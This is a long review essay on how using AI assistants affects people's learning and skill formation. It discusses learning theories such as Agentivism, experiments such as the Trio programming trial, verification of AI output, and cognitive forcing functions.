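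The complaint about cognitivism is the weakest of the four. Cognitive psychologists' work on desirable difficulties is already largely about when making a task easier does harm. Yan and Gašević partly concede this, since they claim to reorganise the older theories rather than replace them.

Gaps in the old theories do little to show which new theory is right, because the same complaints lead other researchers to different theories. Li and Zheng (2026), in *Generativism*, fault the same four theories on much the same grounds, without citing Agentivism. They define learning as the deliberate co-construction of knowledge through repeated interaction between a person and an AI, so they count getting better at working with the AI as a form of learning. A pupil who becomes skilled at questioning and directing a chatbot, but still can't write an essay alone, has learned something under Generativism.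 Under Agentivism she has learned only what she can do with less help. Li and Zheng also want pupils to gain lasting understanding of their own, so the two theories would often lead to the same lesson, but to different grades for this pupil. A separate paper, *Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Transformative Catalyst for a Learning Paradigm Shift*, also uses the name Generativism and asks whether learning with AI amounts to a new paradigm.

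Connectivism faced a similar problem. Li and Zheng recall that Verhagen called it a view about teaching, not a theory of learning, and that Kop and Hill thought its claims largely overlapped with constructivism. Both objections could apply to Agentivism.

### Can the theory be wrong?

Agentivism is still new, and little published work criticises it directly. Trifonov and Levit (2026) discuss it briefly in *The generative paradox* and describe their proposal as compatible with it. The theory's most serious difficulty is in its own definitions.

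In 2025 Yan and colleagues defined learning as an enduring change in knowledge or behaviour that results from experience, and that people can retain and transfer independently. That definition leaves open what causes the change, whereas the 2026 Agentivist definition includes the supposed causes. Taken literally, the 2026 definition implies that a student who copied an AI's essay, checked nothing, and a month later could write just as good an essay alone would not have learned. No experiment could then find learning without verification, because the definition excludes it.

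Two other terms raise the same problem. Yan and Gašević define reconstruction as reworking AI output into knowledge or skill that the person can later use with less support. Someone who rewrites an essay three times but needs just as much help with the next one has therefore not reconstructed it, so the claim that reconstruction produces lasting skill is true by definition. They also define assisted performance as success with AI "without sufficient evidence" of durable understanding, so assisted performance is, by definition, not evidence of learning.

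The propositions mostly avoid this problem. The third, for example, compares people who re-explain or revise AI material with people who accept it, and an observer can tell which someone did without knowing their later score. Researchers can test the theory if they define learning by its result, such as performance on a delayed unaided test, and define checking and rebuilding by what people do. Yan and Gašević expect some mechanisms to show up in chat logs and revision histories, and others to require delayed tests or close analysis of what learners say. They warn that without better measures, Agentivism could remain "a persuasive conceptual vocabulary".

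Verification raises a separate problem, because people may need to have the skill already to check the work. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper on university mathematics, distinguishes cases where checking is easy from cases where it takes full competence. A student can check the solution to an equation by substituting it back in. Judging a long proof is much harder, and a student who can recite a definition but not use it may be unable to judge an argument that depends on it. Similarly, the pupil with the essay can look up where the 20% came from, but judging whether the whole argument holds together takes the ability the essay was supposed to teach.

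In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation leaves operators responsible for rare failures but takes away the practice that would prepare them to handle those failures. In the blog post *deescalating the ai learning debate*, Potkalitsky sets out a related view for AI, that people need to have produced work themselves before they can judge well whether someone else has. If so, a beginner should write first and check the AI's version afterwards.

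In discussing boundary conditions, Yan and Gašević expect useful delegation to differ between a novice writer and an advanced programmer, and they expect learners to benefit unequally depending on their prior knowledge. But Bjork and Bjork had already made much the same point about desirable difficulties.

That overlap raises the question of what is new. The second prediction, that inconvenient checking improves later transfer, is close to the existing idea of desirable difficulties. The third resembles findings from decades of research on self-explanation, in which learners explain their own reasoning. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* cites a meta-analysis of 64 studies in which prompting learners to do this produced moderate gains. ICAP, a scheme that Chi and Wylie published in 2014, already predicts that learning improves as engagement moves from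 passive to active, constructive and then interactive. *With a Thermomix You Lose the Ability to Cook* (2026) uses ICAP to sort uses of AI, comparing them with uses of a kitchen machine that does much of the cooking. ICAP already classes students who outsource whole assignments as passive, so their case doesn't require a new theory.

Agentivism still adds two things. In most experiments on desirable difficulties, the researcher decides how hard practice will be, whereas people using a chatbot decide for themselves and can change their minds. The material in those experiments is also usually correct, so participants need only learn it, while people using AI must also decide whether to believe it. ICAP ranks interactive engagement highest, but Agentivism warns that people may have a lively conversation with AI without examining its bad suggestions.

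An experiment could show whether these additions matter. Two groups would get the same AI draft and spend the same time and effort on it, one checking its claims against sources and the other recalling it from memory. If both groups did equally well on a later test with new problems, effort alone would explain the benefit and the theory would not need to treat verification separately. Riva, La Rocca and colleagues (2026) apply a similar standard to their own concept of "cognitive capital", the stock of knowledge and abilities that lets people learn and adapt. In *When AI performs, what remains?*, they write that the concept will be justified if it explains later learning better than existing concepts do.

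### Other names for the same divide

Other researchers use different terms to distinguish AI use that builds skill from AI use that doesn't, and the choice of terms can change how a particular case is classified.

*AI Meets the Classroom* (2024) distinguishes two ways students use AI. They use it as a substitute when it does some of their learning activities for them, such as practice exercises, and as a complement when it supports those activities, for example as a tutor. Two laboratory experiments found no significant overall effect of AI on learning. A later exploratory analysis suggested that substitution can have a benefit, since students who used AI this way covered more topics, while those who used it as a complement understood their topics better.

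Labour researchers more often write about automation and augmentation. *The AI Skills Shift* (2026) analysed 3,364 patterns of use from the Anthropic Economic Index, which tracks how people use Anthropic's AI, Claude. It classed 78.7% as augmentation, where people worked with the AI, and 21.3% as automation, where they told it to complete the task. The largest augmentation group, 32.5% of the total, was people repeatedly refining the AI's output. These labels describe the style of the conversation and do not show what people could do afterwards, so the high share of augmentation is not evidence that they are keeping their skills.

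Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, compared similar labels with students' later test results. A research assistant read each student's ChatGPT conversation and marked whether the AI had done the work for the student, with the student, or both. Students who had AI do the work kept less of what they had gained. But the students had chosen how to use ChatGPT, and Contractor and Reyes call this evidence descriptive.

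Trifonov and Levit use the term "generative substitution" for cases where AI production displaces the human work through which a particular ability should develop. Delegating transcription during a proof may do a student no harm, but delegating the strategy may remove the point of the exercise. The same help can be trivial for an expert and harmful for a beginner, so classifying it requires knowing who is using it and what they are trying to learn. Riva and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between offloading a task and offloading the practice that builds a skill.

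*Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) starts from the philosophical claim that intelligence consists in a process, not its output. It follows that tools should preserve that process for the person instead of replacing it. But nearly every use of AI leaves the person some process, if only deciding what to ask, so a designer still has to know which process matters for the skill in question.

These vocabularies classify ordinary cases differently. For example, the pupil might ask the chatbot for a complete essay on banning cars, then spend an hour asking for changes until she is happy with it.

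| Vocabulary | What decides the label | The pupil's hour of changes |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation or automation | Whether she works with the AI or just gives it the task | Mostly augmentation |
| Substitute or complement | Whether AI replaces a learning activity or supports it | A substitute for drafting |
| Generative substitution | Whether AI displaces the work that should build the target skill | Yes, if the aim was to learn drafting; less clearly if it was to learn editing |
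| Preserving or replacing the process | Whether she still carries out the process that matters | Replaces drafting, preserves some judging |
| Agentivism | What she delegated, checked and rebuilt, and what she can then do alone | Poor delegation, some checking, no rebuilding; a later essay without AI would settle it |

Augmentation and automation are the easiest labels to count in millions of chat logs, but they are the least closely related to learning. Generative substitution is more closely related, because a teacher must name the target skill before deciding whether the help is harmful. Delegation, verification and reconstruction are more useful for experiments, because researchers can change one while holding the others fixed. For example, they could give two groups the same AI draft and the same sources to check it against, then ask only one group to rewrite the argument from memory.

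## Which parts of a task can be handed to AI without losing the skill?

Kuhn, Gerjets and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems*, distinguish, much as Trifonov and Levit do, between delegating routine work and delegating the work that builds a skill. They call the first "outsourcing", as when a programmer has AI type out a list of file names, and consider it generally harmless. They use "cognitive offloading", a term that usually covers both cases, only for handing over the thinking that would have produced the learning, such as designing the whole program.

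Their explanation comes from cognitive load theory, which starts from the fact that people can hold only a little in mind at once. Some mental effort goes into building schemas, the organised knowledge that lets an expert see many details as one familiar thing. If AI formats a student's references, she has more attention left for her argument. If it drafts the argument, she misses the effort that would have built the schema. In Bergh and Vassar's experiment, students using ChatGPT found the second and third programs less demanding than students using web search did, and three of them finished the third in under a minute. The ChatGPT group also remembered less, so Bergh and Vassar think ChatGPT took over the effort that builds schemas. They are inferring this, because the experiment measured how hard the work felt, not what the effort achieved.

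To apply the distinction in advance, someone has to name the skill and list the parts of the task. Writing a program or an essay usually involves framing the problem, deciding what counts as a good answer, producing the answer, and routine typing.

Someone can hand over nearly all the parts of a task at once. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, a player of the board game Othello typed "where?!" to the assistant and then "now?" four times. The assistant named a move, sometimes adding a general principle. This player did well with the assistant and poorly without it, but this is only one example.

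### Skills people have and skills they are learning

Aysa Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, distinguishes people using a skill they have largely formed from people who are still forming it. The same person can be in either group, depending on the task. A senior engineer becomes a learner again when she starts using a programming library that is new to her, and a student may be an expert at something outside the course.

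Whether people already have the skills for a task could explain why AI seems to help in some studies and do harm in others. Anthropic had estimated from observational data that AI can cut the time for some work tasks by 80%, but those were tasks for which people already had the skills. The company suggests that AI may speed up work that uses well-developed skills and also hinder people from learning new ones, but says this needs more research.

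Students seem to hand over demanding work more often than routine work. Fan cites Anthropic's analysis of 574,740 student conversations, in which the AI's work was most often creating something new (39.8%) or analysing (30.2%). Kuhn and colleagues would worry about students handing over these operations. But a student who has AI analyse a data set for a history essay may not be trying to learn data analysis, and we can't tell from the conversation logs what each student was meant to learn.

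### Fifty-two programmers and a new library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested what happens when working programmers use AI to do something new. Both researchers had ties to Anthropic. They recruited 52 people who wrote Python, a common programming language, at least once a week. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, although more than half reported at least seven years of coding. None had used Trio, a Python library for asynchronous programming, which lets a program do other work while it waits for something such as a download.

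After a short warm-up without AI, everyone had up to 35 minutes for two Trio tasks. They had to write a timer that printed a message every second while other functions ran, and a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. Everyone got instructions, starter code, a short explanation of the relevant ideas and access to web search. Shen and Tamkin randomly gave half of them an AI assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a full, correct solution to both tasks. The researchers told everyone to work as fast as possible and said a quiz would follow.

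The quiz had 14 questions on the ideas behind the two tasks, and nobody could use AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, an effect of 0.738 SD (p = 0.01, so a gap this large would appear by chance about 1% of the time if AI made no difference). The AI group's average was 17 percentage points lower, or about a quarter lower, though news reports often described it as "17% lower". The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points and doesn't exactly match the rounded averages.

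The AI group took about 23 minutes on average and the group without AI about 25, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.39). But the averages understate how much AI helped, because four of the 26 people without it ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished.

The gap was largest on debugging questions, which asked people to find and explain faults in code, and smallest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, but they plausibly suggest that people without AI did better on debugging because they met more errors during the tasks, typically three compared with one for people with AI. Some of those errors came from misunderstanding Trio itself, so fixing them made people work through ideas covered in the quiz.

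The AI users seem to have noticed some of this. They rated their own learning lower than the other group rated theirs, unlike the pupils in Turkey who used GPT Base. One wrote afterwards, "I feel like I got lazy".

### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by what they had asked for and how much they had done themselves. They found six patterns.

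| Pattern | What people handed over | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI delegation | All the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Progressive AI reliance | Little at first, then all the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Iterative AI debugging | Finding faults, fixing them and confirming the fix | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Conceptual inquiry | Explanations of ideas only | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
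| Hybrid code-explanation | Code, with an explanation in the same request | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Generation-then-comprehension | Code, followed by questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The table covers 24 of the 26 AI users, and one of the other two had no recording. Half of the 24 followed a pattern with an average score of 65% or more. These 12 people averaged about 69%, close to the 67% average of the group without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%.

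The people who used AI for debugging took the longest and scored the lowest, so time spent on a task does not guarantee learning. Like the group without AI, they ran into errors in their code, but they left the assistant to fix them. The people who asked the AI only about concepts also ran into many errors, but they fixed them on their own.

It is less clear that people needed to write the code themselves. Two people had AI write all of it, then asked the assistant questions to check their own understanding, and they had the highest average quiz score of any group. Apart from those questions, they worked almost the same way as the delegation group. With only two people, though, one bad quiz would have changed the average a lot.

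Nine AI users pasted the assistant's code and nine retyped it by hand. The two groups' quiz scores were about the same, though the people who pasted finished sooner. This fits the view that routine typing is safe to hand over. But Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of the quiz because they did not want to penalise errors in syntax, the exact spelling and punctuation that a programming language requires. If retyping code helps people remember syntax, the quiz would not have shown it.

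The trial provides almost no evidence about framing problems or setting criteria, because everyone, with or without AI, got the problem and the criteria in the instructions. A programmer who asks AI what to build and whether the result is good delegates much more than anyone in the trial could.

### Did the pattern cause the score?

Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned who got the assistant, but people chose how to use it. The trial is therefore good evidence that having the assistant lowered scores, but much weaker evidence that one way of using it was better than another. Across the whole field, Fan similarly distinguishes the interface that researchers assign from the share of the thinking that people actually do. In her review, three experiments randomised the interface and none randomised the share of the thinking.

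People who asked about concepts may have understood more to begin with, because asking a precise question about asynchronous programming takes some understanding of it. Someone who is lost can only paste in the error message. Among the AI users, those with a larger share of debugging requests scored lower (a correlation of −0.41). Relying on AI to fix errors may have prevented learning, or people who were learning little may have needed more fixes.

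Shen and Tamkin also divided the patterns into high-scoring and low-scoring after they had seen the scores, so some of the difference comes from the sorting itself. The 69% average doesn't show that using AI well left learning unharmed, because the better half of the group without AI would also have beaten that group's average. In its own summary, Anthropic says that the analysis doesn't draw a causal link between the patterns and learning.

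A study of logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), has the same problem. People who asked for AI help in the middle phase later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, while those who had not asked solved 3.86. The researchers randomly varied the cost of asking, but each person still decided whether to ask, and weaker solvers had more reason to.

In the Trio trial, the progressive reliance group asked questions during the first task and delegated the second. Shen and Tamkin attribute the group's low scores largely to the second task's concepts. Participants may have got stuck on that task, which would explain both why they delegated it and why they didn't know its concepts. If they had been weak programmers in general, we might expect them to do badly on both tasks' concepts.

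A later experiment comes closer to changing a single operation. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, randomly gave 54 computing students one of two AI tools for building a small web game, a variant of noughts and crosses. One was a coding agent that edited the student's files directly. The other was a chatbot that gave only syntax help and generic snippets of up to five lines, so students had to write or adapt the code themselves. The main difference between the groups was who produced the program.

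The agent group finished sooner and built more accurate games than the chatbot group, but scored more than 0.8 SD lower on questions about their own code. When both groups had to add features using only the chatbot, the agent group did slightly better, apparently because they started from better code. After adjustment for the quality of the first version, the chatbot group did better.

This is stronger evidence than the six patterns provide that having AI write a program reduces understanding more than getting help with syntax does. It leaves open how much skill the students gained, because the questions were about code they had just submitted, not new problems. The students also had more than five years of coding experience on average, and there was no group without AI.

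Balepur and colleagues also compared how the agent users wrote their requests. Most students copied the assignment's criteria into the prompt at some point, and those who did averaged 65% on the comprehension questions. The nine who translated criteria into technical instructions, saying which part of the page should change and how, averaged 74%. The six who asked the agent to explain the code averaged 64%, although they had slightly more background knowledge than the others. The groups could overlap, and students again chose their own approach. Still, the result casts doubt on concluding from the Trio patterns that asking for an explanation is enough.

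### What critics said about the Trio trial

Several programmers wrote detailed criticisms of Shen and Tamkin's paper, some of them stronger than others.

With 26 people in each group, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 SD, so the gap is probably real but its size is very uncertain. Shen and Tamkin registered their plan and marking scheme in advance, and a pilot with 20 people also found lower scores with AI, which makes a fluke less likely.

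sicpers.info's *Opinionated Read* argues that the quiz, which came straight after the tasks, measured recall of something people had just done, and that skill a week later could look different. Anthropic accepts that the trial leaves this open. Faster forgetting can't explain an immediate gap, though, and the gap in Bergh and Vassar's experiment was still there after two days. *Opinionated Read* also suggests that programmers with one to three years' experience got faster with AI without learning less, but the trial included only four such people.

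The blog post *Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"* objects that the trial unfairly compared tools with no tools. People without AI worked under time pressure in a bare interview website, apparently without the usual automatic code completion, while the assistant could supply syntax on request. This is a good reason to doubt the time results but a weaker objection to the quiz results, because worse tools and more stress would more naturally lower the scores of the people without AI, and they scored higher. It could still matter if struggling with the bare editor taught them things they would not have had to learn in a normal one. Shen and Tamkin had seen a version of this problem in the pilot, where people lost time on Python syntax unrelated to Trio, so they gave everyone syntax hints in the main trial. In effect, they outsourced a routine operation so that people could practise the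 one they wanted to measure.

The trial's instructions also encouraged people to use the assistant to finish quickly. Programmers who could choose freely might use it less, or more sensibly. The AI users varied a great deal in how they used it. Of the 25 with recordings, 21 asked for at least one explanation and only 16 had the assistant write any code. The result is best read as the effect of having an assistant and some encouragement to use it, under a deadline that favoured speed over understanding.

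Some people spent up to 11 minutes writing requests, which helps explain why AI saved so little time. Goedecke writes in *How does AI impact skill formation?* that half of the AI users retyped some or all of the assistant's code, and calculates that the rest were 25% faster than people without AI. He thinks GPT-4o was an odd choice when better models existed. These points apply to the time saved more than to the learning lost. Shen and Tamkin expect that people using tools that need less typing would save more time and learn even less. In Balepur and colleagues' study, people using agents did finish faster and understand less.

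Goedecke argues that people who work faster get more chances to learn. If AI users learn 75% as much from each task, they catch up by doing a third more tasks. The Trio figures allow a rough check. The delegation group took 19.5 minutes against about 25 without AI, so they could have done about 1.3 times as many tasks. They scored 0.58 times as high on the quiz, and 1.3 × 0.58 is about 0.75, so they would have learned about a quarter less per hour. This understates the loss, because some quiz points probably came from guessing or earlier knowledge. For the people who asked only conceptual questions, the same calculation gives about 1.1, slightly more per hour than working without AI. But the groups were small and chose their own approach, and the calculation assumes that every new task teaches as much as the last.

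He also points out that employers pay software engineers to deliver working code, not to learn. For someone who will never need Trio again, a low quiz score does little harm. Shen and Tamkin are concerned with people who will have to supervise AI-written code, for whom debugging is the skill that matters.

### One bug, three requests

In the Trio trial, people had to write a function called `delayed_hello` that waits 2.1 seconds and then prints a greeting. Suppose a learner writes this:

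```python
async def delayed_hello():
    trio.sleep(2.1)
    print("Hello World!")
```

The greeting appears immediately, with a warning that something "was never awaited". The word `async` marks a function that can pause while other work goes on. Calling such a function, by writing its name followed by brackets, only prepares the work. Nothing happens until the program runs it, usually with `await`. The learner prepared a wait but never ran it. The correct line is `await trio.sleep(2.1)`.

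She could ask the assistant for the answer ("Fix this function"), for a hint ("Don't fix it, but where should I look?") or for a concept ("What does it mean to await something?"). Each request leaves her different work to do.

| Operation | Asking for the answer | Asking for a hint | Asking about the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the faulty line | AI | AI narrows it down, she finds it | She does |
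| Knowing the rule | AI, perhaps without stating it | She recalls it or looks it up | AI explains it |
| Applying the rule to this code | AI | She does | She does |
| Running the code to see if it works | She does | She does | She does |

A learner who asks AI to fix a bug practises only running a program that works. Asking for a hint makes her retrieve the rule from memory, which is useful if she has met it before but frustrating otherwise. A beginner may therefore do better to ask about the concept, because the answer supplies the rule but still leaves her to see that it explains the bug. In trials by Grace Liu and colleagues, people who used AI mainly for hints and clarification later did better without it than people who mainly asked for solutions. Participants chose how to ask, however, so the type of request may not have caused the difference.

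The difference would show on a new problem. Trio programmers use an object called a nursery to run several functions at once. Suppose the learner writes `nursery.start_soon(delayed_hello())` and gets an error. If all she remembers from the first bug is "add `await`", she will add it here, and the code will still fail. The nursery needs the function itself so that it can start the work when it is ready, and the correct version drops the inner brackets: `nursery.start_soon(delayed_hello)`. Someone who understood that brackets only prepare the work has a good chance of seeing this. Shen and Tamkin singled out the errors from both mistakes as ones that force people to learn how Trio works.

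Learners who ask AI for less than the full answer may still get none of this practice. *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (2026), a paper on AI tutors for programming, describes an earlier study that compared an unrestricted assistant, a tutor that could not write code, and no AI. Both kinds of AI raised scores on the task, but neither increased how much people learned. The paper's explanation is that a system that does less of the work does not necessarily require more of the learner. If the assistant's hint is "one word is missing before `trio.sleep`, and the warning names it", the learner types the fix herself but has almost nothing left to work out.

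## Does checking the AI's work teach the person anything?

By running the program, the learner with the Trio bug can find out whether the AI's fix works, but she learns little about what `await` does. Checking can improve the work by catching the AI's mistakes, and it can build or maintain the checker's own ability. Yan and Gašević's theory depends on this benefit to the checker, but researchers have mostly measured how much checking improves the work.

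### Checking an equation and checking a proof

Suppose a student asks a chatbot to solve x² = 3x, and it answers x = 3. She substitutes 3 for x and confirms that both sides equal 9. She can do this in seconds without knowing how to solve the equation. However, the chatbot has missed another solution, x = 0, which is easy to lose by dividing both sides by x. Substitution can confirm a solution but can't show that it is the only one. To notice that one is missing, she has to know that equations of this kind can have two solutions.

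Suppose a student asks a chatbot to prove that if the square of a whole number n is even, then n is even. The chatbot writes that an even n equals 2k for some whole number k, so n² is 4k², which is even, and the claim is proved. The algebra is right, and because the claim is true, she would never find a counterexample by trying numbers. But the argument shows that even numbers have even squares, when it should show that only even numbers do. A correct proof could start with an odd number, 2k + 1, whose square is 4k² + 4k + 1, which is odd, so an even square can't come from an odd number. To see the mistake, the student has to know where a proof of this claim should start, and by then she could nearly write the proof herself.

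*Ascertaining Learning* calls the resulting problem "verification instability". One hopeful plan for mathematics degrees is to let AI produce the work and teach students to judge it. This can be safe for work like the equation. But students have mostly learned to judge proofs by doing the kind of work they would now hand over, so the plan may erode the skill it relies on. Many undergraduates already struggle to judge proofs, and the paper cites research in which they relied on surface features such as format and symbols. In the Trio trial, the AI users fell furthest behind on debugging, a skill people need to check code.

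Correct calculations can also lead to a bad decision. *Ascertaining Learning* gives the example of deciding how many fish people can safely catch from a lake each year. Suppose the lake can hold 10,000 fish and a small stock would grow by 40% a year. In a standard model of population growth, the stock grows fastest when the lake is half full, adding 1,000 fish a year, so an AI may report that a catch of 1,000 is sustainable. A student who checks only the arithmetic will find it correct and miss the risk. If a hard winter cuts the stock from 5,000 to 4,500, it will add only 990 fish a year, and people who keep catching 1,000 will eventually empty the lake.

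The paper proposes a remedy: students should delegate only what they can check themselves. Under this rule, they would keep doing routine integrals until they could verify the AI's answers. The paper supports the proposal with reasoning but no new data, and it leaves open whether people must do a kind of work by hand before they can judge it. If students could learn to judge proofs just as well by comparing good and bad ones, the instability would be much less serious.

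Checking also takes more effort for weaker students, because it requires subject knowledge that they lack. Dang and Nguyen (2026), in *Verified, not generated*, call this the "judgement burden". They studied a first-year economics course in which, for one half of the course, students received AI-generated podcasts, questions and study guides that a named teaching assistant had already checked. Compared with the other half of the course and with the previous year's students, their exam marks were 2.34 points higher out of 50, and about three-quarters of that gain came from the lowest fifth of marks. No group received unchecked materials, so the extra materials may have helped whether or not anyone had checked them. Students may also have moved revision time to the half of the course with more resources. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that beginners always benefit from having to do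 their own checking.

### Why a slightly better checker might stop doing the work

People who are able to check the AI's work may choose not to. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who weighs effort against results when choosing how often to give a task to the AI and how hard to check its output. Delegating saves the effort of doing the task by hand, but checking takes effort, and so does redoing the task by hand whenever a check finds an error. Workers differ in how efficiently they do the task themselves and in how many errors they catch with a given amount of checking (verification reliability).

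This example uses the paper's default settings. The worker succeeds at 75% of tasks and the AI at 65%. Success adds 8 units to the worker's payoff and failure subtracts 6. Doing the task by hand takes a fairly efficient worker 1 unit of effort, so the payoff is 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 − 1 = 3.5. The table compares this with the payoff from delegating, for two workers whose verification reliability is 0.35 and 0.36. Each worker does the amount of checking that maximizes their payoff.

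| What the worker does | Success rate | Effort | Payoff to the worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task by hand | 75% | 1.00 | 3.50 |
| Delegates without checking | 65% | 0 | 3.10 |
| Delegates and checks, reliability 0.35 | 74.0% | 0.87 | 3.49 |
| Delegates and checks, reliability 0.36 | 74.3% | 0.88 | 3.52 |

The worker at 0.35 does best by hand, and the worker at 0.36 does best by delegating. Neither gains from a mixture, because each delegated task changes the payoff by the same amount, so if delegating one task is worthwhile, delegating all of them is better still. A tiny improvement in checking can therefore move someone from delegating nothing to delegating everything.

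The better checker succeeds slightly less often than before, which may matter more to an employer than to the worker. In the paper's settings, the employer gains and loses more from each result and is less affected by the effort involved, so the switch to delegation lowers the employer's payoff from 7.20 to 7.05. The employer gains from delegation only if the worker's verification reliability is above about 0.39. In the model, the employer can lose out without anyone being lazy or mistaken, because the worker saves effort while the employer bears most of the loss from the extra errors.

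Abilities are fixed in this model, so it can't show whether checking teaches anything, but it does show how much practice a worker could lose. The worker at 0.35 does every task by hand, while the worker at 0.36 redoes only the roughly 12% of tasks where a check finds an error. Huang and colleagues didn't model the effects of lost practice, but if it made that worker slower by hand, delegating would become even more attractive, and the change could be hard to reverse.

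Real workers probably wouldn't switch so sharply. When Huang and colleagues added a penalty to the model that rises with delegation, the switch became gradual. They also applied the model to data from one clinician who read 38 X-ray cases, as an illustration rather than a test. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on every finding in 17 cases. With AI, the clinician did so in 15 and took about a third less time. This fits trading a little accuracy for speed, but a difference of two cases could easily be chance.

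### Making people judge first

If people check too little on their own, a designer could make them think before they accept an answer. Doctors have long used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for this purpose, and psychologists call such steps cognitive forcing functions. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to AI advice. Earlier research had found that people made better decisions when they decided for themselves before seeing an AI's recommendation.

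In their experiment, 199 people looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace, and with what, to cut carbohydrates while keeping a similar flavour. A simulated AI correctly identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrates 75% of the time. Some people saw its advice and an explanation immediately. Others saw the advice only after making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

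| Questions | No AI | AI advice with a forcing step | AI advice shown at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the AI was wrong | 49% | 27% | 8% |
| All questions | 42% | 57% | 56% |

People followed the AI's wrong advice 64% of the time when they saw it at once and 48% of the time with a forcing step. Forcing reduced over-reliance, but people still did much worse on those questions than people with no AI. Across all the questions, forcing made no detectable difference to how well people did. There was also no detectable difference between the three forcing steps, so the experiment does not show that judging first works better than simply waiting. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The people who benefited were mainly those who enjoy thinking hard.

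Later results are mixed. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), people who had to write their own response before seeing the AI's were still affected by its errors. When that requirement was removed, they relied on the AI more, perhaps because the extra step had felt like too much effort. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested forcing steps in AI-assisted writing, but it mainly measured trust, over-reliance and how much critical thinking people felt they had done, rather than learning.

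Buçinca and colleagues did not test anyone without the AI afterwards, and few experiments on forcing have. Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, describes three that did, by Krzysztof Gajos and Lena Mamykina, in which people judged the nutrients in meals. People who decided first and then saw the AI's recommendation and explanation learned no more than people who were only told whether they were right. People did learn when the AI gave an explanation without a recommendation, or when they answered first and then read a correct explanation. Judging first was therefore not enough, and what people read afterwards also mattered. In a later experiment, Buçinca and others found that people made better decisions on their own immediately after using the AI if its explanations had contrasted the right answer with a likely misconception.

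### A month of discussing the news with a chatbot

People might also learn by watching a chatbot do the checking and explain its conclusion. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, tested this with 67 people over four weeks. In three sessions, participants judged whether news pictures with headlines were real or fake. They then discussed each item with a chatbot that looked for evidence and tried to persuade them of the right answer, judged those items again, and finally judged new ones alone.

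Accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points after the discussions. The best measure of lasting skill is the scores from the start of each session, before any help. By week 4 these were 6.8 points lower than at the start of the study, with a 95% confidence interval from 15.3 points lower to 1.7 higher. So there was no sign that people had become better at spotting fakes, though it isn't clear that they had become worse.

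Accuracy on the new items at the end of each session was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, almost entirely because people missed more fakes. Rani and colleagues suggest that AI may damage people's ability over time, but the study had no group that worked without AI for the same four weeks, so people may instead have become tired or bored. Accuracy had recovered somewhat by the start of the next session, which fits tiredness or short-term reliance better than a lasting loss of skill. Of the 105 people who began, 38 dropped out or failed attention checks, so those who remained may not have been typical.

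The researchers had also removed every item that the chatbot misjudged in advance, so people had little reason to question it. People tended to detect fakes better after conversations in which the chatbot asked guiding questions, though slightly worse during them. This fits the idea that people learn more when they do some of the reasoning, but it is one of many correlations the researchers examined and doesn't show that the questions caused the improvement.

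### How to measure what checking leaves behind

Trattner designed a protocol for separating these possibilities, in the framework for studying AI fact-checking tools that introduced the tool-removal cost. He recommends assigning people at random to four groups:

- *Answer-first AI*: people see the AI's verdict and explanation before judging a claim.
- *Evidence-first AI*: people see the evidence and make a judgement before the AI reveals the same verdict.
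- *Active practice*: people check similar claims without AI.
- *No additional practice*: people spend the same time on something unrelated.

Everyone takes a test without AI before practising. Straight after practice, the AI groups judge new claims, with the tool available for a random selection of them, to measure how much worse they do without it. About one or two weeks later, all four groups judge more new claims without AI. Trattner calls the difference between two groups on this delayed test the epistemic transfer effect, meaning the effect of earlier practice on later independent judgement. Researchers should correct any false impressions at the end, or sooner if waiting could do harm.

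As in the algebra example, the result depends on the comparison group. In Trattner's invented figures, the tool raises scores by 20 points while it is available. On the delayed test, people score 70% after AI practice, 70% after active practice and 60% after no practice. He calls the AI's effect relative to active practice "verification on loan", because the tool helped while people had it but left them no better at judging alone than active practice did. To claim that two groups are equal, researchers should decide beforehand how large a difference would still be negligible, then show that the true difference is very likely to be smaller.

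The protocol is a proposal, and each study he reviews lacks some part of it. In one, AI fact-checks that were sometimes wrong made people worse at telling true headlines from false ones, but the researchers measured this while people had the AI's help. In another, AI help raised scores on a fast-changing decision task while it was available, but the researchers detected neither harm nor benefit afterwards. Rani and colleagues used new items and several sessions but had no comparison group.

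A study that Trattner uses as an illustration comes closest to testing whether judging first builds lasting skill. The researchers randomly assigned 552 American adults to answer-first AI, evidence-first AI or practice with sources, and each person practised on ten health claims. After a median of eight days, 474 of them returned to judge sixteen new claims, with evidence but no AI. The evidence-first group did no better than the answer-first group. Its estimated odds of a correct answer were about 21% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 38% lower to almost exactly equal.

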